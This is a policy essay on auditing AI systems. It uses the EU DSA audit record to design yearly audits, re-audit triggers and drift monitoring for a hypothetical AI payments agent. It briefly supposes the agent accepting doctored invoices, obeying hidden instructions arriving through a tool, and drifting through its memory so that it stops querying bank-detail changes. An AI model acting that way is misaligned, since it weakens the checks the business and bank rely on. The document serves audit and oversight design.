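The DSA audits are the best public evidence of what happens when companies hire and pay auditors to check a new kind of duty. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the first reports, which covered 19 services and were published in late 2024. The table's columns add up to about 1,300 applicable requirements. The auditors found full compliance with 81% of them, partial compliance with 7% and non-compliance with 3%, and reached no verdict on the remaining 8% or so.

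Wikipedia met all 77 of its applicable requirements. Booking.com met 33 of 80 and failed 17, and its auditor couldn't judge the other 30. At Zalando, an online fashion shop, the auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. LinkedIn's auditor couldn't verify the figures in the company's transparency report because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind it.

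Even the number of services that failed something depends on how failure is defined. Zornetta's table shows outright non-compliance at eight of the 19, and her text adds Zalando. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative conclusions in every report except Wikipedia's. The two counts agree if "partly compliant" is treated as negative, though it isn't a category in the Commission's rules.

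In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 21 published reports had negative overall opinions, by Compact's count. This sounds alarming, but a service had about 69 applicable requirements on average in the first round. If it met each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would still have about a 97% chance of failing at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{69} \approx 0.97$$

When almost every company gets the same overall opinion, that opinion no longer helps a reader choose between them. The first page of the audit report on the payments agent should therefore give the conclusion for each control.

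### How researchers judged the DSA audits

Researchers mostly criticized the first round. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the companies' own processes and documents and showed limited evidence of independent testing. Few auditors systematically compared transparency reports with the public database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions. In the payments audit, the equivalent mistake would be to read the log without checking it against the bank's list.

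*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how Ernst & Young audited Facebook against the text of the law, supplemented by Facebook's own definitions. Their contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, and Holznagel found no case where the auditor called any of the company's definitions insufficient. If the manufacturer could set its own definition of a "prompt" shutdown at four minutes, it would likewise pass its own test. The bank or insurer should agree to the criteria before the audit starts.

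Researchers disagree about the cause. Zornetta puts much of the blame on the rules, which require reasonable assurance but set no benchmarks for compliance. Holznagel replies that auditors can't assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and considers differences between auditors an advantage because they reveal open questions. Both explanations seem right for broad duties, such as assessing a platform's risks to public debate. The payments audit mostly avoids the problem because its criteria can be specific figures, such as 90 seconds or 10,000 euros.

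Auditors also withheld conclusions where they might have been most useful. Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, because the Commission was already investigating them and might hold evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and notes that Facebook had cooperated fully. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

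An opinion covers the evidence the auditor could obtain, so the possibility alone that someone else has more evidence is a poor reason to withhold an opinion. If the police were investigating a fraud at the manufacturer, the auditor could still report whether staff had approved the payments, and mention the investigation.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give conclusions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. But a more critical auditor can still be wrong. Zornetta recounts that FTI concluded X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires, while the Commission's preliminary charges accused X of failing to do so.

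### Publishing without helping an attacker

If the report described the slow shutdown in full, a fraudster would know when to strike. The report could also reveal which doctored invoices fooled the agent. The manufacturer has good reason to withhold such details, but a company can give the same reason for hiding embarrassing findings.

Different readers need different versions:

| Reader | What to give them |
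|---|---|
| Board, bank and insurer | The full report, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Regulator, if there is one | The full report, with trade secrets marked |
| Suppliers and the public | The opinion, the conclusion on each control, the number of open findings and the reasons for any redactions |

The public version could state, without mentioning weekends, that the shutdown control failed its test for part of the year and passed a later one. Once the auditor has confirmed that a repair works, there is little reason for secrecy, so each security redaction should have an expiry date, such as six months after the repair.

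In Illinois, the developer redacts the report, and the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to check the redactions. A developer could remove a paragraph about a failed control and leave a favorable summary above it. The ban on false or misleading statements about the framework offers some protection, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A stronger rule would require the auditor to confirm in writing that the public version fairly represents the full one. The auditor's review should take a day or two at most.

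EU law allows platforms to redact only the public version of the audit report. The Commission receives the complete report, so it can still read anything a platform redacts unnecessarily.

### When findings become evidence

Cooley, a law firm that advises AI companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings may serve as evidence in investigations and lawsuits against the companies that paid for the audits.

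The concern is well founded in Illinois. Developers write their own frameworks and can be penalized for breaking them, so, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out, they face legal risk wherever their practice differs from their published commitments. An auditor who describes such a difference gives the Attorney General a signed account of the violation. Private individuals can't sue under the Act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, so an injured person might still cite the published report in a negligence case.

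Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, and a company could ask its lawyers to commission one so that they can advise on the results. Privilege would probably protect some of that advice, but it could hardly protect a report that the law requires the company to publish. It also doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the bank's record of a late payment remains available to a court even if the manufacturer sends a copy to its lawyer.

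Legal privilege can weaken an audit if the company keeps its candid work in its lawyers' files and gives the official auditor only the less candid material. The auditor should therefore treat a document withheld as privileged like any other refused record.

Auditors who fear lawsuits may also soften their language. An auditor might write that the manufacturer "could further enhance its shutdown procedures" when the agent kept making payments for four minutes after it was told to stop. This is harder to do when the report includes measurements, such as "240 seconds against a limit of 90."

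Lawmakers could make it safer to write candid audit reports without excusing the conduct they describe. American federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as evidence of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. The rule doesn't necessarily cover the report that led to the repair. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to auditors' recommendations, or reduce penalties for weaknesses that a company disclosed and repaired on time. Full immunity would go too far, because a company that knew about the slow shutdown for a year and did nothing should not be able to keep the report from a supplier whose money disappeared.

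Candid reports can also help a company. If the manufacturer repaired the stop function two weeks after the drill, a report that records the repair is good evidence that it took the problem seriously.

### Following up on unresolved findings

X's audits show how a company can avoid repeated criticism without fixing the problems an auditor found. In the first audit, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and other features contributed to risks for society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its duty to assess these risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation, as Albert reports.

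The DSA let X do this, since a company may reject recommendations if it gives reasons, and may change auditors. Changing auditors can help, because a new one may notice what the old one missed. But FTI's findings had no lasting effect on the next report. The European Commission's rules require a new auditor to consider earlier audits when planning the work, but not to state whether the company has fixed each problem those audits found.

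The manufacturer's contracts with its auditor, bank and insurer could close this gap:

1. **Keep one list of findings for the deployment.** It should stay the same when the auditor changes, and each entry should have a responsible manager and a deadline.
2. **Let only an auditor close a finding.** The manufacturer can report that it has made a repair, but somebody independent has to test it.
3. **Carry every open finding into the next report.** A new auditor who disagrees with an old finding should explain why.
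4. **Agree on consequences in advance.** The bank might halve the payment limit if a severe finding is still open after its deadline.
5. **Treat a repeated finding more seriously.** A gap that was tolerable in 2028 may show in 2029 that managers ignore the reports.

The test for closing a finding should match the original failure. For the unlogged payments, the provider could give each administrator a separate account and set up an alarm that goes off when logging stops. The auditor would then switch logging off on the test copy to check that the alarm works, and compare three months of live payments with the log.

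The shutdown repair needs more testing than the one successful drill in November. If the stop function works within 90 seconds in all 59 of 59 independent trials on the test copy, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. At least one more drill should take place at a weekend, with the real staff. To address the late notice, the manufacturer can rewrite its procedure in an afternoon, and the auditor can plant an incident to check whether the clerks follow it.

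Some findings will stay open for good reasons. If the provider needs until September 2029 to replace its logging system, the manufacturer could accept the risk until then, provided a board member signs the decision and staff compare the bank's list with the log every week. The next auditor should test that weekly comparison as a separate control.

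## Deciding whether once a year is enough

The bank receives the report for 2028 on 1 March 2029 and waits a year for the next one. Before then, the provider may replace the model behind the payments agent, and the manufacturer may give the agent a new tool or a higher limit. The bank needs to know how much of the report it can still rely on after such changes.

### The case for a yearly cycle

An annual audit suits most people who use the report. The manufacturer's accounts cover a year, and its insurance policy probably renews annually. A full year also includes the busy weeks before Christmas and the summer holidays, when the usual approvers are away. Readers can compare one year with the next because the periods are equal. If staff were late approving 12 payments in 2028 and 30 in 2029, something has probably got worse.

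Longer periods also give more evidence about rare events. Suppose 120 suppliers change their bank details in a year, and the auditor finds that staff confirmed every change by telephone. The auditor can then rule out a failure rate above about 2.5% with 95% confidence. From the 30 changes in a single quarter, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 10%, so a quarterly opinion would be much weaker than a yearly one.

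At the invented price of 90,000 euros each, four full audits a year would cost the manufacturer 360,000 euros. Auditing 1,000 deployments that often would take more than 1,300 full-time auditors, instead of the 333 needed for annual audits.

### What changes between audits

Suppose the provider replaces the model three times a year and rewrites the agent's instructions every month, while the manufacturer changes a tool or permission four times. That makes 19 changes a year, or one about every 19 days. These numbers are invented, so an auditor should take the real ones from the change records. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

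The reporting delay makes this worse. If a change in early January 2029 weakens the agent, the bank may not read about it until 1 March 2030, almost 14 months later. For changes spread evenly over the year, the average wait is about eight months.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Each finding needs its own conditions, because it would be wasteful for the whole report to lapse when only some findings are affected. A new model, for example, doesn't change what staff approved last year.

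### When a change counts as substantial

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43* applies this duty even if the same customer keeps using the system. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Changes to systems that keep learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

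CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition of a substantial modification to a hiring tool that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer then uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the vendor only replaces the underlying model with a newer one that predicts much more or less accurately. It depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. CERRE is a think tank, and its series on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

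Providers can therefore reduce later assessments by describing future changes broadly at the start. An auditor would have little use for a plan that contained only the line "we may update the model". A better plan would list the tests that a new model must pass and the lowest acceptable score.

A change to one system can also affect an unchanged system that uses its output. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system sets its alarm thresholds by those ratings. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may now receive ratings outside the range its makers tested, and perform worse. The payments agent could have the same problem if the manufacturer's purchasing software began to write purchase orders differently.

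After a substantial modification, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change didn't affect. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, for this principle. None of this binds the manufacturer, but its contract with the auditor could adopt the same principle.

### Drift without a recorded change

An agent's behaviour can shift even when nobody installs anything. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases, which would look like this in the payments agent:

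- **Planned adaptation.** The agent chooses between tools on a documented list. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it isn't a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning.** The provider retrains the model on the clerks' corrections. This may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent keeps notes between sessions. After clerks approve three changes of bank details for one supplier, it notes that this supplier's changes are always fine, and it stops querying them.

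The last case is the hardest for the law, because the Blue Guide's test for software was written for separate, dated updates, whereas an agent's memory changes a little every day. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the AI Act's requirements, because its provider can't show that it still behaves as it did when assessed. The reasoning seems sound, and it doesn't rule out agents whose drift the provider can trace.

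They propose saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, measuring its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. The provider also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. With the saved copies, an auditor could give the same 300 invoices to the January and June versions of the agent. If the model and instructions are the same but the results differ more than repeated runs of one version do, the memory is the likely cause.

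Setting the threshold takes some care. Suppose the agent queried 2% of invoices during the audited year, or about 23 of the 1,150 it handles in a week. An alarm could go off when the number of queries $x$ in a batch of $n$ invoices is more than three standard deviations from what the audited rate $p$ predicts:

$$|x - np| > 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

When the count covers a single week, the alarm goes off below 9 queries or above 37. If the agent's rate falls to 1%, it will make 11 or 12 queries in a typical week, and the alarm will miss the drop about four weeks out of five. When the count covers four weeks, the alarm goes off below 64 queries. The agent would make only about 46, so the alarm would almost certainly catch the drop.

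The baseline has to be the audited year. If the software compared each month with the one before, the rate could fall by a tenth every month without setting off the alarm, reaching 28% of its original level after a year. An alarm doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since suppliers may have started sending cleaner invoices.

### Certificates that last for years

Notified bodies can issue certificates that last much longer than a year. The European Commission's *Article 44* allows up to five years for AI in regulated products and four for systems in the AI Act's listed areas of use, with extensions after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

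In between, the notified body carries out "periodic audits" of the provider's quality management system under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which sets no interval for them. The notified body can test the certified AI systems again but doesn't have to, so an audit may consist mostly of checking procedures.

The annex is stricter about known changes, and a provider must tell the notified body before making any that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. An auditor of the payments agent could likewise issue a short supplement to the yearly report after a change.

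Few agents will have such certificates, because most providers in the listed areas assess themselves. But the 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends surveillance of quality management to AI in many regulated products. It also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should plan their own monitoring after sale.

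### Three designs

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit alone | Controls that failed during the past year | New weaknesses, for up to 14 months | The manufacturer, at a predictable price |
| Yearly audit, with partial re-audits after certain events | Weaknesses that a known change introduces | Gradual drift, and changes nobody declares | Whoever makes the change, if the contract says so |
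| Continuous monitoring, reviewed yearly | Sudden or gradual shifts in normal work | Weaknesses that no real invoice has exposed yet | The provider builds it; the manufacturer's staff answer the alarms |

Existing schemes combine these designs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), from an industry group, call for an independent assessment at least once a year and again after significant changes. Under the guidelines, auditors also check that a company has built continuous, automated security tests into its release process. These tests are more frequent than the audit but less independent, because the company runs them itself. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports on the very largest AI developers would be both frequent and independent.

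Monitoring is attractive because it is mostly automated, but it can't replace attacks on a test copy. If a new model would accept doctored invoices but no fraudster has sent one yet, every monitored figure will look normal. Someone also has to respond to the alarms, including false ones. With a threshold of three standard deviations, one figure checked weekly gives a false alarm about once every seven years, but 20 unrelated figures give one about every four months.

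The auditor shouldn't run the monitoring system either, because it would then be auditing its own work. The bank could produce some of the figures, such as the number of payments to new accounts each week, without relying on the manufacturer or the provider.

A yearly audit with partial re-audits seems best for the payments agent, with monitoring of a few figures to catch drift between audits. A yearly audit alone would be enough for an agent that seldom changes, but the manufacturer would have to show from the change records that its agent seldom does.

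### Triggers for the payments agent

CERRE sorts changes into four groups: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the people and responsibilities around them. The list below covers all four and adds incidents. The numbers of working days in it are invented.

| Trigger | Tests to repeat | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Doctored invoices, attempts to split large invoices, shutdown with sub-agents running, two weeks of matching payments with the log | 8 |
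| Higher payment limit | The bank's enforcement of the limit, approvals above it, the worst-case loss, the time allowed for a shutdown | 2 |
| New tool | Permissions, logging of the tool's calls, hidden instructions that arrive through it, shutdown while it is in use | 5 |
| Serious incident | The control that failed, a search for similar cases, the time taken to report | 6 |
| Change of overseers | Planted payment requests, a weekend drill, access to the bank's emergency line | 4 |

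Raising the payment limit can turn a pass into a failure even if the software hasn't changed. The 90-second limit for a shutdown was based on payments of up to 10,000 euros. At 20,000 euros per payment, the agent would have to shut down within 45 seconds to keep the same accepted loss. The repaired stop function took 70 seconds, so it would be too slow.

In a year with three new models, one new tool and one change of overseers, the re-audits would take 33 days and cost 49,500 euros, adding 55% to the cost of the yearly audit. If six of the eight days for each new model go into testing software that 100 customers use in the same form, and those customers split the cost of that testing, the manufacturer's re-audit total would fall to about 23,000 euros.

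The provider should pay for tests of changes it chooses to make, though it will probably pass some of the cost on in its prices. The manufacturer should pay when it raises the limit or replaces its approvers.

If changes trigger expensive checks, companies also have a reason to call a change minor or to postpone a useful repair. An urgent security fix should go in immediately, with tests following within, say, ten working days. Small changes to the agent's instructions could be tested automatically, and the auditor would check a sample of the results at the end of the year. The contract could require a partial re-audit after every tenth small change to stop a provider from splitting a large change into small ones. The auditor should also compare the provider's version history with the notices it sent, because a change the provider doesn't report won't trigger any checks.

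### A new model two months after the audit

Suppose that on 10 April 2029 the provider announces a new model for 1 May, two months after the auditor signed the report. Only some of the report's conclusions would still hold.

| Conclusion in the March report | After 1 May | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approved large payments in time in 2028, apart from four that the auditor couldn't confirm | Still true | Nothing |
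| The bank rejects unapproved payments above 10,000 euros | Holds while the bank's settings stay the same | Checks the settings |
| The agent doesn't split large invoices | Lapses | Gives large invoices to the test copy |
| The agent rejects 99% of doctored invoices | Lapses | Repeats all 300 trials |
| The log contained every payment in 2028 except 60 | Still true of 2028, uncertain for the new model | Matches the first two weeks of payments |
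| Since the November repair, staff can stop the agent within 90 seconds | Probably holds | Repeats the trials on the new version |
| Clerks reject 40% of planted requests | Uncertain if the requests look different | Plants a few more |
| Staff recognise and report incidents on time | Holds while the staff and procedure stay the same | Nothing |

The log needs another check even though nobody has changed the logging software. A new model may, for example, send several tool calls in one reply, which left gaps in SWE-agent's logs. The manufacturer also still needs the 59 shutdown trials that would help close a finding from 2028. If the auditor runs them on the new version in April, they can count towards both closing that finding and checking the new version.

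The auditor gives the same 300 doctored invoices to both models before the switch, while the provider still runs the old one. The old model accepts 3 and the new one accepts 12. If the models were equally good, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Most of the 12 are scanned invoices with a changed account number. The bank could keep the 10,000-euro limit but require a person to approve every payment to a changed account until the provider fixes the fault and the auditor retests the model.

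Without a partial re-audit, the bank would probably keep relying on the 99% figure until 1 March 2030, while the agent made about 50,000 payments with the new model. The next yearly audit should report results for the two models separately. If the auditor pooled trials in proportion to the months each model ran in 2029, failure rates of 1% and 4% would become an average of 3%, which is not the failure rate of either model.
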